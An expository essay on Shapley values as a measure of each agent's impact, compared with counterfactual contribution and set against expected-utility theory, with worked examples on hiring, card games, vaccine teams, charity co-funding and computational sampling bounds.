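# Shapley values as a measure of each agent's impact, and their use with expected-utility agents

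## Agents, coalitions and expected utility

The Shapley value divides what a group of agents produces together among its members. In the simplest case, two agents complete a job that neither could do alone. Suppose an organisation has one vacant post, and the only qualified applicant would otherwise be idle. The two produce 100 units of value if the applicant takes the post, and nothing otherwise. How much of the 100 did each achieve?

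An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. If an applicant and an organisation produce 100 units together and nothing apart, the applicant adds nothing by joining first and 100 by joining second, so the average is 50. The organisation's share is also 50. A common alternative is to credit each agent with what would be lost without it. Here that gives each agent all 100 units, for a total of 200, twice what the pair produced. In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere gives the even split in a discussion of hiring and argues that the Shapley value is generally a better measure of an agent's impact than the loss its absence would cause.

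### What a coalition is worth

The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can make binding agreements. N is the set of all the agents, and n is their number. An agent may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the analyst has to list them. Any subset S of N is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. The worth of a coalition, v(S), is the value that the agents in S produce when only they take part. The coalition with no members has a worth of 0. In the hiring case, the organisation alone and the applicant alone each have a worth of 0, and together they have a worth of 100.

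An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is what the agent adds by joining it. For an agent i outside S, this is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The counterfactual contribution is the marginal contribution to everyone else:

v(N) − v(N without i).

Sempere expresses counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. This is the same quantity when N includes everyone who affects the result.

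With two agents, each can join either nobody or the other agent. *Shapley values an introductory example*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with three agents. Players A, B and C pool their cards, and the pooled hand scores 50 for a pair, 100 for three of a kind and 200 for four of a kind. A holds two queens and a king, B holds a queen and two kings, and C holds a single queen.

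| Coalition | Pooled hand | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | Q Q K | 50 |
| B | Q K K | 50 |
| C | Q | 0 |
| A and B | Q Q Q K K K | 200 |
| A and C | Q Q Q K | 100 |
| B and C | Q Q K K | 100 |
| A, B and C | Q Q Q Q K K K | 300 |

A's marginal contribution depends on which agents A joins. It is 50 when A plays alone, 100 when A joins C, 150 when A joins B, and 200 when A joins both, which is A's counterfactual contribution. B's figures are the same as A's, although B holds different cards. C adds nothing alone, 50 when joining either A or B, and 100 when joining both. The three counterfactual contributions add up to 500, although the hand is worth only 300.

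It is easy to work out what a coalition of card players would have produced, because the remaining cards stay the same when a player leaves. But people and organisations adjust. An organisation that loses one applicant may find another, and the applicant may find other work, so Sempere has to stipulate that his applicants are otherwise idle. Every number in a table like the one above depends on a similar assumption about the missing agents.

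### Expected utility

The card game also has a scoring rule. Outside such games, someone has to choose the units of worth, and agents usually have to act before they know the outcome. Decision theorists handle both problems with utility, a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

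Suppose that the organisation has yet to decide whether to advertise its post. A search costs 30 units and a successful hire brings in 100, so the organisation assigns a utility of 70 to a search that finds someone, −30 to a search that fails, and 0 to leaving the post closed. It puts the chance of finding someone at 60 per cent. The expected utility of advertising is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (−30) = 42 − 12 = 30.

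This is more than the 0 for leaving the post closed, so an organisation that maximises expected utility advertises. If the chance were 20 per cent, the same sum would give −10 and the organisation would not advertise. The 60 per cent may be the organisation's own degree of belief, as theorists often read such figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that it could equally be an objective chance or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants, and that the formalism works under any of these readings.

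Why should an agent care about the average, and not, say, about the worst case? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from preferences and derived the numbers. The preferences in question are over lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the usual modern statement these preferences have to meet four conditions:

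- The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
- An agent who prefers one lottery to a second, and the second to a third, prefers the first to the third.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

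The proof in HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, starts with conditions on preferences, uses them to construct a utility for every lottery, and then shows that this utility equals the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. An agent who meets the conditions therefore behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, even if the agent never calculates it.

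In the hiring decision, we can set the utility of the best outcome, a successful search, at 1 and that of the worst, a failed search, at 0. The utility of leaving the post closed is then the chance of success at which the organisation would be indifferent between searching and leaving it closed. If that chance is 30 per cent, the closed post has a utility of 0.3. Advertising with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected utility of 0.6, so it is again the better choice.

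These are the earlier figures on another scale, since multiplying 1, 0 and 0.3 by 100 and subtracting 30 gives 70, −30 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that the utility function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". This means that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives figures that describe the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, differing only in their zero point and the size of a degree. The ratios between gaps stay the same, so on both utility scales the step from a closed post to a filled one is seven thirds of the step from a failed search to a closed post.

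This freedom causes no difficulty for a single agent, but it does for a group, because a coalition's worth is a single number covering several agents. The preferences of the organisation and the applicant don't settle whether 70 units for the organisation are more than 10 units for the applicant, since doubling all of either party's figures would still represent the same preferences. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argued that a theory of value suited to bargaining needs utilities that measure intensity, not just a ranking of preferences, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want a thing as well as whether they want it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result provides a measure of intensity within each agent, but no common unit between agents.

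### Credit, reward and choice

Joint work raises three questions that are easily confused: who gets credit for what happened, how to reward the agents so that they do well in future, and what an agent should do next. Credit is for past work, whose outcome is known. Rewards have to fit a budget, and they change how people behave. An agent's choice depends on probabilities and on what the other agents will do. A measure that suits one of these purposes may be quite wrong for another.

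In the card game, the team would lose 200 if A left. But the team can't pay each member the amount it would lose if that member left, because it would owe 500 in total and its winnings are only 300.

Affordable rewards can still create bad incentives. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) describes how some scoring rules in forecasting tournaments make it profitable for a forecaster to mislead the others, for example by publishing obviously flawed reasons for a correct position. Such a rule might identify the best forecasters quite accurately and still make the group's forecasts worse.

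The gap is wider between how much credit an agent deserves and whether it chose well, as the Covid vaccines show. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, another Forum post, notes that regulators in Europe and the United States approved the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna vaccines at about the same time. Without any one of them, the other two would have remained, so the counterfactual contribution of each looks tiny. This is a poor measure of credit, since hardly anyone would say that the three teams together achieved next to nothing. Nor does it show that any team was wrong to begin. One reader replied under the post that all three decisions were correct at the time, since no team knew that the others would succeed.

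In the post's example, each of three teams has an independent 50 per cent chance of developing a vaccine. A team that assumes the other two will make an attempt makes a difference only if both of them fail and it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If a working vaccine is worth three times the cost of an attempt, the expected gain from one more attempt is 0.125 × 3, or about 0.38 times its cost, so the team should stay out. If all three teams reason this way, there is no vaccine, even though a single attempt with no rivals would have an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

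The post presents this as a fault in counterfactual reasoning. The reader replied that 12.5 per cent is correct only for a team that is certain the other two will try. Once the others decide by the same rule, the figure no longer applies, and three teams with the same aims could talk and agree who goes ahead. The reader is right about the arithmetic, but thereby concedes that a team cannot work out its counterfactual contribution until it has a view about how the others decide, and this is often the hardest thing to know.

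An agent can also earn credit for a bad decision. Sempere discusses a party that spends heavily on a project almost certain to be a waste, but a second party turns up by luck and rescues it. The Shapley value gives the first party a share of the eventual success because it depends only on what the coalitions produce, not on the party's intentions or what a reasonable agent in its place would have expected. To correct for this, Sempere proposes averaging the value over the outcomes that were possible at the time.

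He ends the 2020 post with a list of uses: to coordinate, to award, to punish, to incentivise and to attribute. Attribution is about assigning credit, and coordination is about choosing what to do. Awards, punishments and incentives are all rewards, though by an award he means one given mainly as an example to other people. He thinks confusing these uses is one way to be foolish with Shapley values, which he considers imperfect for the social purposes on the list.

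### Where the proposal comes from

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley addressed a different question from these three, namely what a game is worth to each player. Game theory assumes that players can evaluate, on their own utility scales, every prospect that might result from a play, and one would expect these to include "the prospect of having to play a game". Shapley argued that if the theory cannot value that prospect, it can handle only fairly simple situations, in which games do not depend on other games. He showed that three simple axioms determine exactly one such value.

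Shapley explicitly adopted three assumptions from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The first is that utility is objective and transferable, which means that players can pass value between them one for one, so a single number can represent what a coalition has. The second is that games are cooperative. The third is that the characteristic function v, which gives the worth of every coalition, adequately describes the game. Expected utility theory does not provide a common unit for different agents' utilities, so the first assumption introduces one from the start.

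Game theorists continued to describe the Shapley value from the player's point of view before the game begins. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, described it as an a priori opinion of what taking part is worth to a player, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, similarly called it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. On this reading, the value is what a player can expect from a game with these coalition worths before anyone has acted. The same function has also been interpreted in other ways. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988), which opens a volume of essays in Shapley's honour, notes that researchers have since derived it from apparently quite different assumptions.

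Sempere's use of the Shapley value is one such reading, and it comes from a different debate, within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in *Doing Good Better* that the good a person achieves is their counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens because of their actions and what would have happened anyway. Sempere's 2019 post collected cases in which this measure gives odd results when several parties are involved, and proposed using the Shapley value instead. Shapley had designed the value to assess a game in advance, but the post used it both to assign credit for impact and as the quantity that donors and organisations should try to maximise.

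The 2020 post is more cautious. Sempere reports that commenters had tempered his enthusiasm, and he lists reasonable properties that the Shapley value lacks. He also sketches speculative ways to combine it with expected values and with decision theory, but gives no formula for either. With decision theory, the issue is which of the other agents' choices to treat as still open.

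## How the Shapley value is calculated

The hiring case has only two joining orders, but with three agents there are six. Suppose that a planner P, a coder C and a tester T build a program together. The coder alone can write a rough version worth v(C) = 30 units. The program is worth v(PC) = 60 if the coder works with the planner, v(CT) = 50 with the tester, and v(PCT) = 90 with both. Any coalition without the coder produces nothing, so its worth is 0.

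The table shows what each agent adds on arrival in each order.

| Joining order | P adds | C adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, T | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| P, T, C | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| C, P, T | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C, T, P | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| T, P, C | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| T, C, P | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 18.33 | 58.33 | 13.33 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The coder adds 30 when arriving first but 90 when arriving last, because a plan and a tester are worth nothing without code. Each row adds up to 90, so the averages do too. The counterfactual contributions are 40, 90 and 30, which add up to 160.

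### From orders to a formula

Several of these orders repeat the same comparison. The planner joins last in two of them and adds 40 both times, since it makes no difference whether the coder or the tester came first. We can therefore group the orders by the coalition S that is already present when agent i arrives. If S has s members, they can arrive in s! different orders (s! is s × (s − 1) × … × 1), and the n − s − 1 agents who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. There are n! orders altogether, so i joins exactly the coalition S in a fraction s!(n − s − 1)!/n! of them. The Shapley value of agent i is

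φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one.

With three agents, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both. The planner's value is then 0/3 + 30/6 + 0/6 + 40/3 = 18.33, as before. In the card game, the same weights give A and B 125 points each and C 50.

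Coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/n, however many there are. This weighting is equivalent to picking a size from 0 to n − 1, with each size equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size at random. This is what Shapley meant by a coalition formed at random.

We can sometimes calculate the Shapley value without listing every order. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least 51 seats and 0 otherwise. If the large party arrives first or second, the coalition still lacks a majority after it joins, and if it arrives fifth or sixth, the coalition already has one. So the large party adds 1 only when it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of the 720 possible orders, and its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties are interchangeable,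 so they split the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

### The four axioms

Shapley justified counting every order equally by proving that only this rule meets his three axioms. Modern accounts usually list four axioms because they separate efficiency from the null-player condition, which Shapley combined into one.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N), so a measure of impact that meets it counts each unit exactly once. Serrano remarks that, strictly speaking, this axiom should have a different name. It covers how to divide what the grand coalition produces, not whether forming that coalition is worthwhile. Suppose the planner and the coder could make 60 on their own, but all three agents together produced only 40 because the tester and the planner quarrelled. The Shapley value would still divide the 40.

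The symmetry axiom requires that two agents get equal shares if, for every coalition that contains neither of them, each would add the same amount by joining it. A and B in the card game are an example. A measure that gave more to the senior of two such agents, or to the one who worked harder, would break the axiom.

The third axiom gives a share of zero to any null player, meaning an agent who adds nothing to any coalition. Being on a team is therefore not enough to have impact. Few agents are null players. Even the three vaccine teams are not, since each would have added a vaccine if the others had been absent.

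The null-player axiom does not follow from the other three, although Sempere writes that it does. Equal division is efficient, symmetric and additive, but it can reward a null player. If a fourth person watches the three agents build their program and contributes nothing, splitting the 90 units equally gives that person 22.50.

Additivity requires that when two games with the same agents are combined, each agent's share equals the sum of its shares in the separate games. Suppose a team works on two projects that do not affect each other, and let v and w be the games for the two projects. In the combined game, each coalition S has a worth of v(S) + w(S). Additivity ensures that an evaluator gets the same figures whether they assess a year's work project by project or all at once.

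The average over orders satisfies all four axioms. The contributions in each order add up to v(N), so the averages do too. Swapping two interchangeable agents in any order produces another order with the same weight, so both agents have the same average. A null player adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. An agent's contribution to a combined game is the sum of its contributions to the parts, and the same holds for its average.

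### Why no other rule will do

The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms begins by splitting the game into simpler ones. In each simpler game, a coalition produces a fixed surplus if it includes every member of a particular group, and nothing otherwise. The coder working alone has a surplus of 30. The planner and the coder make 60 together, 30 of which the coder could make alone, so the pair has a surplus of 30. By the same subtraction, the coder and the tester have a surplus of 20. These surpluses add up to 80 of the 90 units that the full team produces, so the remaining 10 is the surplus of all three together.

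| Indispensable group | Surplus | P's share | C's share | T's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| P and C | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| C and T | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| P, C and T | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Total | 90 | 18.33 | 58.33 | 13.33 |

The axioms determine every agent's share in each row. Agents outside the group are null players, so they get nothing. Agents inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the sum of those shares. By additivity, each agent's value in the original game is the total of its column.

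We can split any game in this way by working up from the smallest coalitions. A surplus can be negative. For example, if two people can each do a job worth 10 alone, but still produce only 10 together, each person has a surplus of 10 and the pair has a surplus of −10. Each person bears half of the pair's loss, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

An evaluator with one real team to assess doesn't need to consider how a rule treats every possible game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even when we apply them only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the team's game, in which only some of its agents can contribute.

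Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a result he obtained with Andreu Mas-Colell that uses only the game and its subgames. They assign a number, the potential, to each group of agents, starting with 0 for the empty group. The only requirement is that the members' marginal contributions to the potential add up to the group's worth. A group's potential is therefore the sum of its worth and the potentials of the groups left by removing each member in turn, divided by the number of members. The potential is 30 for the coder alone and 0 for the planner or the tester alone. It is (60 + 30 + 0)/2 = 45 for the planner and the coder, (50 + 30 + 0)/2 = 40 for the coder and the tester, and 0 for the planner and the tester. For all three it is (90 + 45 + 40 + 0)/3 = 58.33.

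Without the planner, the potential falls from 58.33 to 40, and the difference of 18.33 is the planner's Shapley value. So an agent's Shapley value is the difference between the group's potential with and without that agent, while its counterfactual contribution is the same difference in the group's worth.

### Is additivity a demand of fairness?

Unlike efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, additivity does not sound like a principle of fair division. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least normative content, "simply a mathematical property" that keeps the solution easy to compute.

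One argument for additivity is that without it, an agent's credit depends on how the evaluator bundles the projects, which gives agents a reason to lobby for one bundle or another. Hart interprets additivity in terms of chance, using an average instead of a sum. If one of two equally probable games will be played, the value beforehand is the average of the two games' values. This interpretation fits Shapley's original question of what a game is worth to a player in advance, but it is less persuasive for assigning credit after the event. An evaluator who has given the planner very little credit for one program may want to make up for it on the next, and additivity forbids this.

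Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, derived the Shapley value without the additivity or null-player axioms. He instead required monotonicity, which means that if a game changes so that an agent's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that agent's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this requirement.

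Monotonicity implies that an agent's share depends only on its own marginal contributions, because if these are the same in two games, the share cannot be lower in either. Hart notes that this condition, which is weaker than monotonicity, is enough for the theorem. Together with symmetry and efficiency, it also implies the null-player axiom. A null player's marginal contributions are the same as in a game where every coalition has a worth of 0. Symmetry and efficiency give every player nothing in that game, so the null player gets nothing in the original game either.

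Scaling the counterfactual contributions so that they add up to the full team's output is an alternative to the Shapley value, but it fails this test. Scaling 40, 90 and 30 down to a total of 90 gives the planner 40/160 of 90, or 22.50. Now suppose the coder and the tester find a better way of working together, which adds 20 to every coalition that contains them both. The full team then produces 110, and the counterfactual contributions become 40, 110 and 50. The planner's scaled share drops to 40/200 of 110, or 22, although the planner adds as much to every coalition as before. The planner's Shapley value stays at 18.33.

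Someone who accepts efficiency and symmetry but finds additivity arbitrary can therefore avoid the Shapley value only by letting an agent's credit change when its own contributions have not. A team that wants its members to share good and bad luck might choose a rule that does this, such as equal division. Such a rule is harder to defend as a measure of what each agent contributed, so for that purpose Young's condition is a better argument for the Shapley value than additivity.

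### Indifference to order

Sempere equates additivity with indifference to order, the principle that an agent's credit should not depend on who came first. In one of his examples, a government builds the infrastructure for vaccination and a charity sends people reminders to use it. Sempere is right that whichever party arrived second should not get credit for all the extra vaccinations, but additivity would not prevent this way of assigning credit.

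A rule that credits each agent with what it adds in the fixed order P, C, T gives the planner 0, the coder 60 and the tester 30. The rule is additive because what an agent adds in a sum of games is the sum of what it adds in each game. It is also efficient and gives null players nothing, but the shares depend on which order is chosen.

The scaled counterfactual contributions, by contrast, do not depend on order, but they are not additive. The coder and tester's improvement amounts to a second game worth 20, in which the planner is a null player with a share of 0. If the contributions were additive, adding this game to the original one would leave the planner's share at 22.50, but the share fell to 22.

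The Shapley value doesn't depend on any particular joining order because it averages each agent's marginal contribution over all orders with equal weight. Symmetry is the axiom that rules out using a single fixed order, since two equally indispensable agents would then get different shares. The joining orders are imaginary, because the function v assigns a worth to each set of agents regardless of when they arrived. If an early start changes what later agents can do, the analyst has to include that effect in the worths.

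### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is another average of marginal contributions. It gives equal weight to every coalition that the agent could join. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these, so the formula is

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum again over every coalition S that does not contain i. It is what agent i would add on average if each of the others tossed a fair coin to decide whether to take part.

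The planner adds 0 alone, 30 to the coder, 0 to the tester and 40 to both together, so the planner's Banzhaf value is 70/4 = 17.50. The coder's is 57.50 and the tester's is 12.50. These add up to 87.50, 2.50 less than the team produced. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but not efficiency.

The missing 2.50 comes from the surplus of 10 that needs all three agents. An agent completes the trio only if the coin flips include both of the others, which has a probability of 1/4. Each agent therefore gets 2.50 of this surplus, for a total of 7.50. The shortfall grows with the size of the group. If ten agents are all indispensable to a project, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/512 of its worth and leaves about 98 per cent unassigned. In other games the total can be too large. Scaling the values to fit would restore efficiency but break additivity, because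 the scaling factor differs from game to game.

In the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, Endriss (2025) compares the two values on a three-player game, says that both look acceptable, and then uses the axioms to choose between them. For dividing credit, efficiency seems decisive, because a measure that can leave 98 per cent of a joint achievement unassigned does not divide it. Other weightings are possible. At the extreme, counterfactual contribution puts all the weight on the largest coalition.

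### The cost of an exact answer

Sempere thinks the difficulty of calculating the Shapley value is one of the main obstacles to its wider use, and he built an online calculator to help. But the calculator still needs the worth of every coalition as input, and n agents form 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 1,024 coalitions for ten agents, 1,048,576 for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. With the formula, we at least don't have to list every order in which the agents could join, of which there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty agents.

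Computers do the sums quickly. Finding the worths takes longer, because each requires working out what a coalition's agents would have produced without the others. At one minute per coalition, simulating every coalition of twenty agents would take about two years. There is less work when some agents are interchangeable. In Serrano's parliament, the small parties are interchangeable, so only the number of them in a coalition matters, and there are 12 cases to consider instead of 64.

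Without such regularities the usual solution is to sample. The analyst draws a joining order at random, records what the agent adds, repeats this many times and takes the average. How many orders are enough? Sempere quotes a writer on machine learning who knew of no good rule of thumb but suspected that a Chernoff bound, a limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray, would provide one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind, gives the number of orders as

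m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here r is the difference between the largest and smallest possible marginal contributions, ε is the largest error we can tolerate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If r is 1 and we want an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, then m is ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 orders.

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. To have 95 per cent confidence in every agent's value at once, we replace 2/δ with 2n/δ, which for twenty agents raises the requirement to 1,337 orders. Each order involves twenty coalitions, so we have to find at most 26,740 worths instead of more than a million. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

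The bound is also of little use for small shares. If twenty agents are all indispensable to a project worth 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.05. An estimate of zero for any of them would be within the permitted error.

Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate. In the programming example, the coder adds between 30 and 90 in a single order, but the average over an order and its reverse is always between 55 and 60. The range narrows because a pair's surplus goes to whichever member joins later, and reversing the order gives it to the other. Each member therefore gets exactly half on average, and only the surpluses of larger groups leave any error. The card game has no surplus that needs all three players, so one order and its reverse give exactly 125, 125 and 50.

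Another way to save work is to use a different rule. We could give each agent what it produces alone and divide the remainder equally, which gives the planner, the coder and the tester 20, 50 and 20. Or we could give each agent its counterfactual contribution and subtract an equal share of the excess over the total, which gives them 16.67, 66.67 and 6.67. With three agents, the average of these two rules always equals the Shapley value. Computing this average for n agents takes only 2n + 1 coalition worths, or 41 for twenty agents.

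With four or more agents, the shortcut is only an approximation, and it can violate the null-player axiom, which assigns zero to an agent that adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose a coalition of four agents is worth 1 if it includes the first three agents and 0 otherwise. The fourth agent is then a null player, but the shortcut gives it −0.125. Sampling whole orders avoids this error because a null player adds zero in every order drawn.

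## Where counterfactual contribution and the Shapley value disagree

Counterfactual contribution and the Shapley value disagree when what an agent adds depends on who else takes part. If the agents did not affect one another, each would add the same amount to every coalition, and both measures would equal that amount. Calculating the Shapley values would then be unnecessary extra work. In a group of twenty, the exact Shapley values take more than a million coalition worths, while every agent's counterfactual contribution can be found from only 21: one for the whole group and one for each way of leaving someone out.

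### Counting too much and too little

Agents are complements when each adds more if the others are present, and substitutes when each adds less. More exactly, they are complements if, for every agent i and all coalitions S and T without i such that T contains S,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

They are substitutes if the inequality points the other way.

The counterfactual contributions of complements sum to at least v(N). If the agents join one at a time, in any order, the amounts they add sum to v(N). Because they are complements, each adds at most what it would add by joining last, which is its counterfactual contribution. For substitutes the inequalities reverse, so the sum is at most v(N).

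An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join, so it is at most the agent's counterfactual contribution when the agents are complements and at least that much when they are substitutes. The planner, the coder and the tester are complements, and each has a Shapley value well below its counterfactual contribution.

Overcounting doesn't require full complementarity. Skoda and Venel (2023) discuss a weaker condition, average convexity. For any coalition, consider the sum of what each member would take away by leaving it alone. Average convexity requires that this sum does not fall when the same members belong to a larger coalition. For a single agent, the sum equals its worth. Now suppose that the sum for some coalition S is at least v(S), and let agent j join. By average convexity, the old members' contributions still sum to at least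 v(S). Agent j contributes v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), so the new sum is at least v(S ∪ {j}). Adding agents in this way until everyone has joined shows that the contributions to N sum to at least v(N).

The surpluses from the uniqueness proof give the exact size of the error. When an agent leaves, the group loses the surplus of every smaller group to which that agent was indispensable, so the agent's counterfactual contribution is the sum of those surpluses. Adding up the contributions counts a pair's surplus twice and a trio's three times. For the programming team this gives 30 + 2 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 = 160. The Shapley value splits each surplus among the members of its group and so counts it once. In general, the counterfactual contributions exceed v(N) by

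Σ (s − 1) × (surplus of S),

where s is the number of agents in S and the sum runs over all non-empty coalitions. A negative result means that they fall short.

### Newton and Leibniz

Sempere's example of undercounting is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it at roughly the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it from the other. Each man's counterfactual contribution is therefore 0. If calculus is worth 1, each man alone has a surplus of 1 and the pair has a surplus of −1. Counterfactual contributions count the pair's surplus twice, once for each man, so they sum to 0. Rescaling them doesn't fix this, because both remain 0. The Shapley value gives each man one half.

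The counterfactual contributions are zero only because the example treats the two inventions as perfect substitutes. If Leibniz's version would have come later or been harder to use, Newton's counterfactual contribution would equal the value of the difference. The same arithmetic applies to a harm that any one of several agents could have caused alone.

Sempere extends the example to the Iodine Global Network, a charity that works on iodising salt. If another organisation would have taken its place, the network's counterfactual contribution is 0 and its Shapley value is half the benefit. Unlike Leibniz, who did invent calculus, the replacement charity never iodised any salt, yet the Shapley value assigns it the other half of the benefit for what it would have done.

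### Joint funding

The next two cases come from *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Sempere supplied some of the numbers. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides bed nets, commits $1 million to distributing them. This leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. AMF alone therefore produces $1 million of value, the Gates Foundation alone $200,000, and the two together $1.4 million.

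In the second case, AMF displaces another funder. Without AMF, the British aid department DFID would have put $500,000 into nets. Because AMF funded the nets first, DFID spends the money on something half as valuable. In a more extreme version, DFID has no other use for the money. The table gives all three versions in millions of dollars, with AMF's figure first in each pair.

| Other funder | AMF alone | Other alone | Together | Counterfactual contributions | Their sum | Shapley values |
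|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 and 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.10 and 0.30 |
| DFID, with a second-best use | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.875 and 0.375 |
| DFID, with no other use | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

With two agents, the Shapley value is halfway between what an agent produces alone and its counterfactual contribution. AMF and the Gates Foundation each get $100,000 of credit for the gain from improving the Gates Foundation's spending. If the Gates Foundation's alternative had been as good as nets, there would have been no gain to share. If it had been one and a half times as good, the counterfactual contributions would have been 0.80 and 0.40, and their sum would have been 0.20 less than the total. So whether two funders are complements or substitutes can depend on what one of them would otherwise have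 done with its money, which is hard to observe.

AMF's counterfactual contribution depends on what the other funder would have done without AMF. The Forum post warns against the common shortcut of assuming that the other funder would have acted the same way. That assumption gives AMF a contribution of $1 million in all three versions, which leaves out the gain from drawing in the Gates Foundation and the loss from displacing DFID.

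### One post, several applicants

In the hiring case, one employer and one applicant split 100 units equally. Now suppose the post has k qualified applicants, all otherwise idle, and the employer can produce the 100 units with any one of them. In a random joining order, the employer adds nothing if it comes first and 100 otherwise. It is equally likely to take each of the k + 1 places, so its Shapley value is 100 × k/(k + 1). The applicants share the remaining 100/(k + 1) equally.

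| Applicants | Employer's Shapley value | Each applicant's Shapley value | Each applicant's counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 66.67 | 16.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 75.00 | 8.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 85.71 | 2.38 | 0 |
| 7 | 87.50 | 1.79 | 0 |

Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants, but these are the figures for six. He also suspects that the employer's share with n applicants is (n − 1)/n, which is correct only if n includes the employer. With k applicants, the employer's share is k/(k + 1), which matches his own figures for one, two and three applicants.

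The employer's counterfactual contribution is 100 however many people apply. With two or more applicants, the counterfactual contributions add up to the correct total of 100, but only because two errors cancel. The employer and the applicants are complements, which pushes the sum too high, and the applicants are substitutes for one another, which pushes it too low. The measures still disagree about every agent. When a second person applies, the first applicant's counterfactual contribution drops from 100 to 0, while their Shapley value drops from 50 to 16.67.

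The employer's share is large because there is only one employer for seven applicants, though Sempere takes his figures to suggest that much of a job's impact belongs to whoever created the position. If seven employers were competing for the only qualified applicant, the applicant would get the 87.50 units. The Shapley value also doesn't depend on who got the job. With seven applicants, the person who does the work gets 1.79 units and the six who were turned away get 10.71 between them. An evaluator who wants to credit work done should find this at least as strange as the zeros.

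Counterfactual contributions can change abruptly in a close election. In an example from *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, 10 million people vote for the better candidate, who wins by one vote and produces $10 billion of benefit. Each of these voters has a counterfactual contribution of $10 billion, for a sum of $100 quadrillion. With one more supporter, no single vote would have been necessary, and each contribution would be zero. If we count only the winner's supporters as agents and take the opposing votes as given, each supporter's Shapley value is $1,000 in the first case and a fraction of a cent less in the second.

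### Two members of one family

Both measures average an agent's marginal contributions, but with different weights. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, describes the whole family of such averages, which he calls probabilistic values. A probabilistic value for agent i has the form

Σ p(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the coalitions without i and the weights p(S) are non-negative and add up to 1. Weber works with voting games, in which every coalition either wins or loses. He shows that any measure of an agent's power must have this form if it meets two conditions. It has to depend only on a weighted tally of winning and losing coalitions. It also has to run from 0 to 1 and give an agent who adds the same amount to every coalition exactly that amount. Weber interprets the weights as the agent's own probabilities of joining each coalition.

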